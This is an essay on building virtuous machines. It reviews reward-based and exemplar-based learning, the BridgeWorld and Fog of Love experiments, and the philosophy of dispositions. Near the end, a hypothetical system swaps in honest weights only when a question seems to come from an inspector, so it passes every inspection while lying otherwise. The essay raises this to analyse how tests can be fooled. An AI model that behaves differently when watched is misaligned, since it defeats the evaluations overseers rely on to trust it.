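But the lesson also stops the robot from attempting some easy rescues. For example, a tired child in perfectly safe water might have need 0.42 and danger 0. Before the lesson, the sum was 0.42 and the robot would have helped. Now the sum is about 0.38 and the robot does nothing, although the failed rescue gave it no reason to ignore an easy one. The rule lowered the weight on need only because need was high during the failed rescue. Praise for easy rescues could raise the weight again later, provided the robot still attempts some.

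### Who chooses the good

Stenseke separates the kind of good that an agent seeks, its *e-type*, from the amount it has obtained, its *e-value*. An agent whose e-type is to gain praise and avoid blame might have an e-value of 2 after receiving praise three times and blame once. The e-value changes constantly, while the e-type usually stays the same.

Two agents with identical wiring can have opposite e-types. If one gains e-value by keeping food and the other by giving it away, the first may learn to beg or steal and the second will learn to share. The learning system works the same way in both, so whatever makes the resulting traits *good* has to come from the e-type. If the robot that robs drowning people had loot as its e-type, the same process would train it to rob very effectively. Stenseke accepts that selfish agents become "virtuous" only in the sense that they get better at being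 selfish.

Human developers choose the e-type. Stenseke deliberately does not say what they should choose, partly because machines with different jobs may need different goods, and partly because human flourishing is varied. A person's happiness can depend on health, a career and the local football team. He cites the philosopher Ryan Tonkens, who asks who would count as a virtuous engineer and whether virtuous engineers could build agents more virtuous than themselves.

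An agent could instead revise its own e-type, as people do. Stenseke imagines Ewa, who wants only fame and fortune until a wise elder persuades her that she is neglecting love and friendship. It is unclear how she could tell that the new values are better, since friendship had no weight in her old ones. He advises caution with machines that can do this, because their new aims might conflict with human ones.

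Even a well-chosen e-type may lose something when it is reduced to a single number. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single reward hides trade-offs between values. A policy that scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness has the same total as one that scores 5 for each. They recommend a separate reward for each virtue, so that one policy beats another only if it does at least as well on every virtue and better on at least one. Neither policy in the example beats the other, so somebody still has to choose between them. Ghasemi and Crowley leave open whether the separate rewards must eventually be combined into one.

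Another option is to reward the virtues themselves. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) proposes that the agent's objective should be excellence in the virtues, and illustrates this with a game in which an immigration officer with a family to support may face bribes. Somebody then has to define excellence in numbers. One way, which Ghasemi and Crowley discuss, is to write down a model policy and penalise the agent for departing from it:

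*J* = E[*R*] − λ*L*

*R* is the ordinary reward, *L* is the average squared gap between the agent's action probabilities and the model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model officer refuses bribes 90% of the time, and a bribe is worth *b* to an agent that refuses with probability *p*. Then *J* = *b*(1 − *p*) − λ(*p* − 0.9)², which is highest at *p* = 0.9 − *b*/(2λ), or at 0 if that is negative. With λ = 5, an agent that trains with bribes worth 1 will refuse 80% of them. If the bribes are worth 4, it will refuse half, and if they are worth 9, it will refuse none. With a larger λ, it takes larger bribes to make the agent stop refusing, but large enough bribes still will. Yet Ghasemi and Crowley think a virtue should persist when incentives change.

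### Learning from exemplars

Some engineers want machines to learn virtues from *moral exemplars*, much as parents usually teach children by pointing to somebody admirable rather than by specifying a reward function. Berberich and Diepold regard specifying a eudaimonic reward exactly as the major challenge in teaching machines virtue through rewards, and exemplars offer a way around it.

The method is inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning finds a policy that earns a given reward, whereas the inverse method starts with somebody's behaviour and estimates the reward that person was most probably pursuing. If a lifeguard leaves her post to save a child but not to fetch a ball, she presumably values the child's life above guarding the beach, and guarding the beach above the ball. The machine then trains on the estimated reward using ordinary reinforcement learning. The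 two steps together are called "apprenticeship learning".

Different aims can produce the same behaviour, as with the honest trader and the fearful one, so the machine may learn the wrong aim. Berberich and Diepold's plan for collecting data makes this problem worse. Old accounts of saints and heroes are too few and too distant from modern life, so they suggest recording many people's behaviour in test situations. They admit that the records would be only as good as the people in them, but expect people to behave better when they know they are being recorded. Being recorded may improve how people act, but it also gives everyone in the data the fearful trader's motive.

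Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, start from a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. People can use the word "water" correctly without a definition, by pointing at the stuff, and Zagzebski thinks they learn words like "honesty" by pointing at people they admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues turn this into formal logic. Their learner is a program that proves theorems, not a neural network, and it relies on a chain of definitions:

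1. An agent *admires* another agent's act if it is pleased, and it believes that the other agent performed the act and that the act's total utility is above zero. The total adds up the value of the conditions that the act brings about, up to some time limit, and subtracts the value of those it ends.
2. An *exemplar* for a learner is somebody whose acts the learner has admired at least *n* times.
3. A *trait* pairs a kind of situation with a kind of action. If somebody is truthful with Alice, Bob and Charlie, the learner generalises to being truthful with anyone.
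4. A learner that believes an exemplar has a trait adopts it, and from then on performs that action in every such situation.
5. A *virtuous person* is an exemplar for at least *n* agents, and a *virtue* is a trait that at least *n* virtuous agents have.

In a small simulation, the learner watches a seller it already regards as an exemplar correctly describe one item as new and another as old. When somebody asks it about a third item, it answers truthfully. But the trait it has learned is to state what it believes *when doing so has positive utility*. An honest seller also tells the truth when it will lose her the sale and please nobody. Stenseke objects that the model seems to rest on consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right, because utility determines whom the agents admire. Govindarajulu and colleagues leave open where the utilities come from.

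A common objection to learning from exemplars is that the learner will copy their faults. The philosopher William Bauer argues that a machine that learns this way can be only as virtuous as the people it imitates, and that it may ignore rules that nearly everyone accepts. The fourth definition could easily lead to copied faults, because it lets the learner adopt any trait of an exemplar, including traits unrelated to the admiration. A learner that admires a surgeon for her courage will also become rude to nurses if it notices that she is.

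Stenseke suspects that a student can sometimes surpass the teacher. The student may have better judgment or a stronger will, and people also learn from bad examples what to avoid. Inverse reinforcement learning partly supports this view, since a machine that works out what a slow lifeguard is trying to do can do it faster. But if the exemplar's aims are bad, pursuing them more skillfully makes things worse.

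In Stenseke's system, an agent takes another as its exemplar if both have the same e-type and the other has a higher score, or e-value. The e-type already sets the standard for who is admirable, so a successful thief is an exemplar for other thieves. A high score may also be due to luck. For example, an agent that has only attempted easy rescues in calm water will have a good record. Stenseke suggests requiring a score so high that luck is an unlikely explanation.

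### Consequentialism in disguise

Stenseke's complaint about Govindarajulu and colleagues can also be made against his own model, which trains its virtues on results too. He considers the charge that the model is just "consequentialism with an extra layer", and concedes that a form of consequentialism drives the learning. He replies that the agent's character, not a calculation of results, produces the act; the courage unit, for instance, makes no forecasts.

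This is a good answer to an objection about how the agent decides. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) describe virtue ethics in much the same way, as a learned policy that looks no steps ahead when it acts because the computation was done during training. Such a policy is fast, which matters in emergencies such as a drowning, though it is sensitive to context. But they evaluate every ethical theory by a single measure of welfare, and treat virtue ethics as one way to approximate the best result with little computation. So a utilitarian could build an agent that acts from character in exactly Stenseke's sense, just to save computation.

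The charge is harder to answer when it concerns what makes a trait a virtue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtue ethics treats virtues and vices as foundational and grounds other moral notions in them. In Stenseke's design, the e-type is foundational instead, and a trait counts as a virtue because it raises the e-value.

Aristotle also connects virtue with flourishing, but he has a defence that Stenseke lacks. Taylor (1998), in *Eudaimonia*, notes that an ethics of flourishing need not be consequentialist, since it may be impossible to specify the good life without the moral life. If living well partly *consists* in acting justly, then justice is more than a means to it. But a machine needs an e-type that it can measure, and its designers have to specify it before the agent has any virtues. Praise comes closest to an exception, because people can praise an agent for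 its character. However, the learning system receives only the praise, so the agent will learn whatever behaviour earns it.

A network trained by reward may still have the trait. A child who became honest through praise and punishment can be an honest adult, and on a dispositional view, how a trait was acquired does not determine what it is. The bigger problem is that the network may keep learning. If people stop praising honesty, the same process that built the trait will undo it, and Aristotle required a firm and unchangeable character. Designers could switch the learning off, but the ability to learn from experience was a large part of the appeal of virtue ethics. Ghasemi and Crowley propose reversing the incentives or swapping the agent's partners to test whether the disposition survives.

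## Experiments with artificial virtuous agents

Stenseke tested a simplified version of his six-part design in a simulated world called BridgeWorld. As far as he knows, this was the first working implementation of machine ethics based only on virtue ethics. He reduced each virtue network to a single number, so readers can check much of the experiment by hand.

### BridgeWorld

The agents live on a central island with bridges to four outer islands. Food grows on only one outer island at a time, and its location changes every four days. Every day, each agent crosses a bridge, collects 1.25 units of food if it picked the right island, walks home and eats 1 unit. Each agent starts with 5 units in reserve, can hold at most 10, and starves if it has less than 1 unit when it is time to eat.

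To break even, an agent has to find food on 80% of days. On the day the food moves, agents can only guess, so about a quarter of them find it. Even if every agent had perfect directions on the other three days, the average would be (0.25 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4, or about 81%, so an agent whose neighbours lie to it will probably starve.

Crossing is also dangerous. On the way out, each agent has a 10% chance of falling into the water, where it drowns unless another agent that used the same bridge that day pulls it out. Agents therefore need each other in three situations, and one virtue governs the response in each:

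- *Directions (honesty).* An agent that does not know where the food is can ask another agent at random. The other agent lies if its honesty is below 0. If its honesty is above 0 and it knows the answer, it tells the truth.
- *Rescue (courage).* For each fallen agent, the program draws a stream level between −1 and +1. A passing agent attempts a rescue if its courage is higher than the stream level. The chance of success falls evenly from 100% at −1 to zero at +1, and a failed attempt kills both agents.
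- *Begging (generosity).* A hungry agent can ask another agent at random for 1.25 units of food. The other agent hands them over if its generosity is above 0.

Each virtue is a number from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceitfulness to truthfulness. The numbers start at random values. After each response to a request, the learning system moves the relevant number by 0.1, in a direction that depends on whether the response raised or lowered the agent's e-value.

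When an agent dies, a new one replaces it. The new agent usually gets the average of the virtues of two randomly chosen parents, but 5% of the time its virtues are random. Since parents pass on values they have learned, a trait can outlast the agent that learned it.

### How much courage is best

The rules determine how brave the agents should be if the aim is to save lives. At stream level *s*, a rescue fails with probability (1 + *s*)/2, and a failure costs two lives, so an attempt costs 1 + *s* lives on average. Letting the fallen agent drown costs one. An attempt is therefore worthwhile only when *s* is below 0. If every agent has courage *c*, averaging over all stream levels gives

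deaths per fall = (3 + *c*²)/4

This is 0.75 when *c* is 0 and 1 at both extremes, so a population of reckless agents loses as many lives in the water as a population of cowards. BridgeWorld therefore has an Aristotelian mean for courage, at *c* = 0.

For the other two virtues, honesty and generosity, only the sign of the number matters when somebody asks for directions or food. An agent with honesty 0.1 answers just as an agent with honesty 1 does. A generous agent gives without checking its own reserve, so if it has 1.5 units left, it hands over 1.25 and starves at the next meal. Stenseke grants that honesty may be "simply good" in BridgeWorld, and notes that Aristotle placed truthfulness between boasting and understatement, not between lying and telling the truth.

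### Results

Stenseke ran each of seven conditions ten times, with 100 agents and 1,000 days in each run. All the agents in a population had the same e-type. Selfish agents gained e-value by refusing to rescue or share and lost it by helping, and honesty had no effect on it. Praise-and-blame agents gained e-value when others praised them for telling the truth, rescuing or sharing, and lost it when others blamed them for the opposite. The third type was a "selfish–selfless" hybrid. Stenseke tested each type with and without exemplars. In the runs with exemplars, an agent could copy all the virtues of a randomly met agent with a higher e-value. In the baseline condition, no agents learned.

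| Condition | Mean death rate | Standard deviation | Gap from baseline | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning (baseline) | 2.452 | 0.508 | | |
| Selfish | 3.037 | 0.257 | +0.585 | 3.2 |
| Selfish, with exemplars | 4.076 | 0.913 | +1.624 | 4.9 |
| Praise and blame | 2.218 | 0.042 | −0.234 | 1.5 |
| Praise and blame, with exemplars | 2.286 | 0.075 | −0.166 | 1.0 |
| Selfish–selfless | 1.843 | 0.033 | −0.609 | 3.8 |
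| Selfish–selfless, with exemplars | 1.803 | 0.026 | −0.649 | 4.0 |

The standard deviation measures how much the ten runs of a condition differed from each other. The last column, which is not in the published table, is based on the standard deviations and shows how easily each gap could have arisen by chance. The standard error of a gap between two conditions with standard deviations *s*₁ and *s*₂ is √(*s*₁²/10 + *s*₂²/10). With ten runs per condition, a gap of less than about 2.3 standard errors could fairly easily arise by chance.

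Selfish learning clearly produced worse results than the no-learning baseline, and selfish–selfless learning clearly produced better ones. Neither praise-and-blame condition differs clearly from the baseline, mostly because the baseline runs varied a lot. This variation presumably arose because nothing pushed the ten populations in the same direction. Natural selection also affected the baseline, so a reward has to do better than natural selection to beat it. Agents that took fatal risks left fewer descendants, and in one run average courage ended at −0.45 and average generosity at −0.28.

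The death rates in the table look too low at first. With 100 agents and a 10% chance of falling in, about ten fall in each day, and selfish agents rescue nobody, so a selfish population should lose at least ten a day. The table probably uses the same scale as Stenseke's graphs, which divide deaths per day by five. If so, the selfish population lost about 15 agents a day, the praise-and-blame population 11 and the selfish–selfless population 9.

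These figures fit the formula for courage well. Cowardly and reckless populations should each lose about ten agents a day to drowning, and a population with courage 0 should lose 7.5. That would leave about five deaths a day from starvation among the selfish agents, one among the praise-and-blame agents and fewer than two in the hybrid population. The agents seem to have learned from praise and blame to feed each other, but also to jump into water where they had no chance. Stenseke likewise attributes the disappointing result to "sacrificial recklessness".

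Exemplars helped the hybrid agents very slightly but greatly harmed the selfish agents, possibly because selfish agents have no incentive to be honest. When they copy a high scorer, they may also copy its lying, and if lying spreads through the population, hardly any agent can find food. Truthfulness could spread in the same way, which would also explain why the ten runs with selfish agents and exemplars differed so much.

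The largest gap in the write-up is that Stenseke defines only two of his three e-types, omitting the selfish–selfless type that the winning agents had. The published description therefore leaves open how those agents learned the right amount of courage. Their reward may have favoured rescues in calm water and penalised them in rough water, in which case Stenseke had already built the mean into the reward and the agents only had to learn it. If they found the right amount of courage from a cruder signal, the result is much more interesting.

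### Two oddities in the rules

An agent begs when its "begging factor" is above 0.2. With a reserve of *R* units, the formula is

begging factor = (1 − *R*/10) × (generosity + 1)/2

Stenseke writes that hungrier and more selfish agents are more likely to beg. The formula does make hungrier agents more likely to beg, but it makes more selfish agents less likely to. With 2 units left, an agent with generosity 0.8 has a factor of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and begs, while an agent with generosity −0.8 has a factor of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and does not.

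Replacing "generosity + 1" with "1 − generosity" would match the text, but completely selfless agents would then never beg, so they would never share with one another, even when some had food to spare. With the printed formula, the completely selfish agents never beg instead, which makes little difference to them because everyone would have refused them. In the same list of rules, the giver also gains food and the beggar loses it, which contradicts Stenseke's description a few pages earlier. So these may be mistakes in the write-up that are not in the program.

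The second oddity is in the learning rule. When a response raises the e-value, the rule increases the relevant virtue if that virtue is positive and decreases it if negative. When a response lowers the e-value, the rule does the reverse. This makes sense for honesty, since an agent with negative honesty has just lied, and rewarding a lie should make it more deceitful. But an agent with courage −0.3 still attempts a rescue whenever the stream level is below −0.3, which is 35% of the time. If the rescue succeeds and the others praise the agent, the rule, read literally, makes it more timid by lowering its courage to −0.4.

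Even so, the average trend is right. The same agent refuses to help 65% of the time, and when the others blame it for refusing, the literal rule raises its courage. They blame it more often than they praise it, so it gradually becomes braver, and we cannot tell from the death rates whether the program contains the mistake. The learning function also receives the stream level as an input, and Stenseke does not explain how the function uses it, so the program may well correct for the mistake.

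### What BridgeWorld supports

The agents acquired tendencies. An agent with courage 0.3 would attempt a rescue at any stream level below 0.3, and this is true even when nobody falls in. Different rewards also led to different death rates, even though all the agents started with random traits. On the input–output version of the view, this is slight evidence that a reward can produce a lasting disposition.

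It is weaker evidence that a *neural network* can acquire a virtue, because each virtue is one adjustable number that the program compares with another number. A thermostat would learn in much the same way if its set point moved whenever people complained about the temperature. On the inner-role version, courage also has links to fear, beliefs about danger and caring about the person in the water, and a single number can't represent any of these links.

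Each dilemma calls on only one virtue, so the agents never face situations that call on several at once, where people most need practical wisdom. An agent cannot, for example, refuse food to a beggar because the beggar has lied to it, or decline a rescue because others depend on it for directions. All the agents in a run also had the same e-type, so the experiment never tested how agents rewarded for helping would fare among agents rewarded for refusing. Stenseke expects free riders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population.

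Deaths are also a crude measure of character. The death count does not rise when an agent tells a lie that starves nobody or rescues another for applause. Stenseke acknowledges that the measure leaves out equality, freedom, respect and justice, and that the agents have no access to it. He would prefer human judges for some purposes.

### Virtue in role-playing games

Another group looked to games for richer dilemmas. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* distinguishes scripted games, whose designers write each dilemma, from systemic games, in which dilemmas develop from routine choices. In the systemic game *Papers, Please*, the player is an immigration officer who may process about thirty travellers before a spy tests the officer's loyalty. Systemic games suit virtue ethics because habits become visible over many ordinary decisions.

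The proposed training method is affinity-based reinforcement learning, which uses the penalty λ*L* from the previous section to keep an agent close to a model policy. For example, a delivery van in Manhattan could learn to prefer right turns because they are safer, even when the shortest route goes left. For the immigration officer, the model policy might favour honesty 95% of the time and loyalty 5%. The proposal includes no experiment. According to the proposal, the trained agent would not understand immigration, family, compassion or food, and "does not have to".

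Vishwanath and Omlin (2026), in *Fog of Love*, describe the experiment that followed. An officer in a simplified version of the game earned a salary for correct decisions, lost money for mistakes, and spent what it had on food or heating for the family. Training steered it towards refusing bribes and feeding the family. Ghasemi and Crowley report that the officer chose the virtuous act more often as λ increased, and that for large λ the rate at which it did so approached that of the model policy. This held at different probabilities of arrest.

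But the formula in the previous section predicts this result. With a large enough penalty, the officer refuses about 90% of bribes, as the model officer does. The experiment is a useful check that the method works in a game with random events, but it offers little evidence about honesty, since an honest officer would not take about one bribe in ten. Ghasemi and Crowley add that there was only one agent, that the risk of arrest did not depend on the agent's actions, and that the results were sensitive to the choice of λ and the model policy.

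### Fog of Love

Vishwanath and Omlin then moved to a board game in which two players act out a relationship. In their version, a game lasts 100 scenes. In each scene, both players choose from the same three randomly generated options, which can raise or lower any of six traits: discipline, curiosity, extraversion, sensitivity, gentleness and sincerity. Each player has private targets for some of these traits, and both need to reach 30 points of satisfaction with the relationship. Satisfaction usually rises when the players choose the same option and falls when they choose different ones, so a player's own targets can conflict with the good of the couple.

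The baseline agents learned from reward alone and reached 39% of their goals. Other agents also had an affinity for a trait. When such an agent was below its target for that trait, training penalised it unless it gave a high probability, such as 60%, to an option that would help. Others had an affinity for satisfaction or for one position on the list of options.

| Affinity of both players | Goals reached | Average reward in tests |
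|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39% | 29.69 |
| Gentleness | 63% | 31.45 |
| Option 2, whatever it contains | 69% | 23.7 |
| Satisfaction | 65% | −8.02 |

Agents with an affinity for a single trait had a success rate of 98% or 99% on that trait. Vishwanath and Omlin regard this as their most significant result, because it shows that a designer can produce a chosen tendency in a complicated and random game without redesigning the reward.

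The third row of the table shows a problem with using the overall success rate to measure virtue. The agents in this row favour the second option in every scene. The options are random, so this preference has nothing to do with character, yet these agents reach more of their goals than the gentle agents do. They succeed because two players with the same habit often choose the same option, and matching choices raise satisfaction.

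The meaning of "gentleness" is also unclear here, because the program sets new targets for every game and a target can be negative. In Vishwanath and Omlin's example, one player needs a sincerity of +5 and a gentleness of −3. An agent trained to have an affinity for gentleness would favour ungentle options in that game, because its training only pushes it towards the target. Across many games, its stable trait is meeting its gentleness target, whatever that target is. Overshooting also counts as success, so the game has no counterpart to Aristotle's excess.

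Vishwanath and Omlin defend using the word "virtue" by citing the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's view that virtues belong to social practices, as strategic imagination belongs to chess. They add that they mean virtue only in a functional sense and that human virtues are different. But strategic imagination makes someone a good chess player in every game, whereas a gentleness of −3 is good play only for the player dealt that card.

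The satisfaction agents reached their satisfaction target 95% of the time, compared with 8% for the baseline, and did about as well as the baseline on their own traits (53% against 52%). When they had to choose between matching their partner and earning more reward, they tended to match. Their training objective combined reward with a penalty for neglecting satisfaction, and that penalty had a λ of 1,000, compared with 5 for the trait affinities. The agents were therefore giving up a smaller incentive for a larger one rather than sacrificing self-interest for the relationship.

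Virtues can conflict in *Fog of Love*, since one option can raise discipline and lower sincerity. When the second player had an affinity for all six traits and the first had none, the second player's success rate on those traits fell to 86%, and Vishwanath and Omlin suggest that the conflicts may be responsible. But when they swapped the roles, the rate was 98%, although the conflicts were the same. They averaged the results of seven trials for each arrangement and give no standard deviations, so readers cannot tell whether the difference is real.

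### Testing whether a trait lasts

Ghasemi and Crowley propose reversing the incentives after training, which none of these experiments did. Their paper, written for a workshop at AAAI 2026, a large AI conference, is a critique and a research plan without experiments of its own, but it is easy to work out how a BridgeWorld agent would do on this test. If an agent has reached an honesty of 1 and the others start blaming it for telling the truth, each lesson lowers its honesty by 0.1, so after about ten lessons it is on the verge of lying. An agent with an honesty of 0.1 would get there after one. The size of the number therefore does matter, because it measures how much pressure is needed to change the agent's behaviour.

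Ghasemi and Crowley hope agents can acquire sturdier traits by learning from each other. The teachers need not be perfect and could be human demonstrations or simple programs that avoid obvious harm. The learners would then use their own interactions to refine what they had learned. For affinity-based learning, they suggest changing λ during training and applying the penalty to only some actions, so that the agent can freely explore the rest.

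Ghasemi and Crowley also sketch a larger system. A filter first blocks any action that breaks a non-negotiable rule. A "router" then sends the decision either to a policy trained for virtue or to one that aims for the best outcome, depending on the context. They leave open whether a system can switch between the two effectively. Honesty is supposed to hold even when lying would produce a better result, so if the router sends those cases to the outcome policy, the system as a whole is not honest, even if the virtue policy is. Any practical wisdom in the system would have to be in the router, which they propose to train through interaction with other agents too.

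### Stenseke's later view

Stenseke revisits this work in his doctoral thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), which includes both of his papers on virtuous agents. He still thinks virtue ethics draws attention to character, which machine ethics had neglected. He expects some readers to find it extremely provocative to describe flourishing and practical wisdom in computational terms, and answers that he meant the design as an adaptable blueprint and a first step, not as a recipe for artificial humans.

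Other parts of the thesis are more critical of the programme. One paper argues that using any ethical theory as a recipe for building machines is unjustified because machines lack capacities such as human-level autonomy and flexibility about norms. Another finds that nearly all the problems posed by the main ethical theories, including virtue ethics, are computationally intractable, which roughly means that large instances take impractically long to solve exactly. The thesis also lists the impossibility of benchmarking machines' moral performance as a challenge for the field. If that is right, ranking e-types by death rate shows which population survives best but not which is morally better.

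Stenseke now recommends designing a machine by starting from a human practice instead of a theory. For BridgeWorld, he had started from theory, taking three virtues from the philosophical tradition and inventing a world in which to exercise them. To follow his later advice, the designer of a lifeguard robot would first go to a real beach and find out what lifeguards do, what swimmers expect of them, and when lifeguards think a colleague should have stayed ashore.

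## When a network's responses amount to a disposition and not a rule

According to a well-known argument, no machine can compute virtue, because machines follow rules and a virtuous person does not act by following rules. If this is sound, experiments like BridgeWorld were pointless. Stenseke takes the argument seriously because similar worries have led many people in machine ethics to avoid virtue ethics altogether.

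### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) examined the reverse of this argument, which concludes that *people* cannot be machines. Its premises are that a person with a definite set of rules of conduct would be no better than a machine, and that no one has such a set. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every eventuality. For example, a driver who knows to stop at red and go at green may come to a faulty traffic light that shows both. But the conclusion does not follow from the premises, just as finding out that Rex is not a poodle doesn't prove that he isn't a dog.

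Turing suspected that people who argue that humans can't be machines because no set of rules governs their lives were confusing rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. Rules of conduct are precepts such as "Stop if you see red lights", which a person can act on and be conscious of. Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". The argument is valid if it is about laws of behaviour, because Turing thought that something is a machine if and only if such laws govern it. But then there is no good reason to believe the premise that no such laws govern people, since nobody could claim to have searched enough to rule them out. Turing had written a small program that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its answers to untried numbers from the ones it had already given, even though the program fixed every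 answer.

The argument about virtue has the same flaw, because it uses "follow rules" in two senses. Machines follow rules in the sense that laws describe their behaviour. The virtuous person does not follow rules in the sense of living by a list of precepts, but her nervous system is presumably governed by the laws of nature too.

Stenseke replies with an analogy to the nervous system. A neuron follows a very simple law, firing either fully or not at all. Yet a brain with roughly 86 billion neurons enables a person to act virtuously, and the person does not follow rules in the way a neuron does. By the same reasoning, a large artificial network need not be a rule-follower just because its units are.

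This is correct, but an objector can point out that the network *as a whole* also computes a fixed function, since the weights and the input determine the output by arithmetic. A rule therefore describes the whole network too, even if that rule would be extremely long. The better answer is that a system can be described by a rule without following it. An equation describes the path of a thrown ball, but the equation plays no part in moving the ball. A cook following a recipe does consult it, so changing "salt" to "sugar" on the page would make the soup sweet.

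A similar test works for machines. The rule-based lifeguard has a stored instruction about rescue, and an engineer who edits that one line changes what the robot does in the cases the line covers. In a large trained network there is usually no such line to edit. (A network might still learn something that works like one, as Stenseke grants, so the test has to be run on each network separately.)

### BridgeWorld's rule for rescues

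Stenseke's own agents do badly on this test. The program that runs them contains a line to this effect:

if courage > stream level, attempt the rescue

Stenseke anticipated the charge that this is "deontology in disguise" and gave two answers. The first is that the traits are meant to produce behaviour that suits the context where conditional rules do not apply. The second is that a network as a whole does not follow rules, even when its smallest parts do.

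Neither answer fits BridgeWorld. Each virtue there is a single threshold, so the behaviour has no larger network to emerge from. A conditional rule also applies. For an agent with courage 0.3, a lifeguard's handbook could include the rule "attempt a rescue whenever the stream level is below 0.3". If a programmer reversed the inequality sign, the agent would attempt rescues only in rougher water.

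The agents learned a number, the maximum danger to accept, much as a new lifeguard might use experience to fill in a blank left for it in the handbook. This still has some value, since knowing how much danger to accept is a large part of courage.

Running a rule is one way of having a disposition, so it is easy to show that a machine has some disposition. It is harder to establish whether its responses are rich enough to be a candidate for a virtue.

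### What the responses must be like

Imagine a network that answers customers' questions for a used-car dealer and has made no false statement in its first thousand conversations. To credit it with a disposition towards honesty, and not merely with a run of true sentences, one would want its responses to have four features:

1. *They hold in cases the network has never met.* If the dealer starts selling boats, the network should be truthful about boats.
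2. *They vary with what is morally relevant.* A network that tells every customer "this car has been in an accident" is right about all the damaged cars, but it isn't honest. And if a customer asks for the previous owner's home address, the network can decline to give it without lying.
3. *They stay steady when irrelevant things change.* The customer's name should make no difference to whether the answer is true, and neither should the size of the dealer's profit.
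4. *They take different forms in different situations.* Sometimes honesty means answering a question, but it can also mean correcting a false impression that nobody asked about, admitting ignorance, or taking back an earlier mistake.

BridgeWorld's courage has the first feature, because it settles what an agent would do at any stream level. It has a little of the second, since the response varies with the danger but nothing else. It has the third only because the agent receives no irrelevant information. A lifeguard robot with a camera would also receive the colour of the swimmer's skin, and ignoring that would be an achievement. Courage lacks the fourth feature. Generosity does better, since it governs giving food, begging for food and asking for directions. Agents with a generosity of 0.5 or more never ask for directions, although asking has no obvious connection to generosity.

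Someone has to make a moral judgment about which features are relevant, and no amount of data on the network's responses can replace it. The four features also don't make a trait good, since a network trained to swindle people could have all four if it adapted its lies to each customer's gullibility and found new ways to cheat when the old ones stopped working.

Short rules do worse. "Answer every question truthfully" applies to boats and doesn't depend on names, but a network following it would also give out the previous owner's address and would never correct a misunderstanding unless asked.

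A disposition can satisfy these conditions to different degrees. Kasirzadeh and McGeer's *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems* distinguishes a disposition's *strength*, which is how likely the response is under the right conditions, from its *robustness*, which is how wide that range of conditions is. A dog may sit every time its master tells it to and ignore everyone else, or sit for anyone but never in a puddle. People may still call the first dog well trained, because its master is the one who has to manage it. But a car-selling network that reliably told the truth only to the dealer's own staff would be no use to customers.

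### Masks and finks

Philosophers call the padding around a fragile glass a *mask* because it keeps the glass from breaking but leaves it fragile. Suppose the dealer installs a filter that replaces any sentence about accidents with "Please ask our sales team". The network still produces the true sentence, but customers won't see it unless the dealer removes the filter.

A *fink* removes the disposition itself when something triggers it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass from a production line. He does nothing to it, but if anyone strikes it, he will instantly cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile. The glass is fragile now, like the others from the line, yet it would not break if struck. A fast circuit breaker is a real-world fink, since it cuts off a live wire when the current starts to flow.

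The dealer could build a fink too. A control program monitors the incoming questions, and when one mentions accidents, it swaps the network's weights for a second set that an engineer trained to reassure customers. The swap can finish after the answer has begun. Lewis points out that a disposition often needs time to manifest, so losing it partway through is enough to prevent the full response. A network that writes its answers word by word could begin with "The car was in" and, after the swap, continue with "excellent condition".

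On Lewis's definition, the network is honest until the swap, because it would have told the truth if it had kept its weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a different view, held by Choi and Gundersen, that a packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. On that view, the network is disposed only to tell the truth about accidents when nothing interferes.

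Lewis's main argument against such views is that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. An unprotected duplicate of the sorcerer's glass is plainly fragile, so the protected glass is fragile too. The duplicate glass is hypothetical, but an engineer can duplicate a network by copying its weights to another computer, without the filter or the control program, and then ask the copy about accidents. If the copy tells the truth, the original weights support honesty. But the customers deal with the whole system, which is not honest. Much of the disagreement is resolved by specifying whether "the network" means the weights or the whole system.

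Masks could easily become an excuse for any failure. *Character and Consistency* (2002), by the philosopher John Doris, discusses a man whose shyness always prevents him from being friendly. He may be friendly underneath, but Doris puts the burden of proof on whoever says so. Temptation is an even worse excuse, because we expect honest people to resist the pull of an easy sale, whereas we don't expect a fragile glass to break through its padding. If a network lies whenever a sale is at stake, it makes little sense to say that the prospect of a sale is masking its honesty.

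Finks can also work in the opposite direction, like the device that makes a dead wire live when someone touches it. Suppose a system's usual weights produce dishonest answers, but its control program swaps in weights that produce honest ones whenever a question looks as if it came from an inspector. The system would then pass every inspection, and more tests wouldn't reveal the dishonesty unless some of them looked like ordinary questions.

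### How reliable a virtue has to be

Because dispositions can be masked or finked, a good definition can't require the response every time. Defining a trait as showing the fitting behaviour in the fitting conditions is too strict, because an occasional failure should not count against a trait. Adding "with some probability *p*" is too lax, because *p* could be no better than chance. *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (Doris 1998) therefore requires a probability "markedly above chance", a phrase Doris admits is vague. He also allows the standard to vary, so that loyalty may require near-perfect reliability, compassion may require only a certain share of the opportunities for it, and a few lapses may be enough to make somebody a coward.

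Doris doubts that most people meet the standard. In a 1972 experiment, the psychologists Alice Isen and Paula Levin left a dime in the coin return of a public telephone for some callers and not for others. As each caller left the booth, a woman working for the experimenters dropped a folder of papers. Of the 16 callers who found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with 1 of the 25 who found nothing. A compassionate person's willingness to help should not depend on finding a dime, and Doris takes this and many similar results to show that small features of a situation often predict behaviour better than character does. Philosophers call this view *situationism*. Situationists accept that people have "local" traits, such as being helpful after finding a dime, but deny that many people have robust ones.

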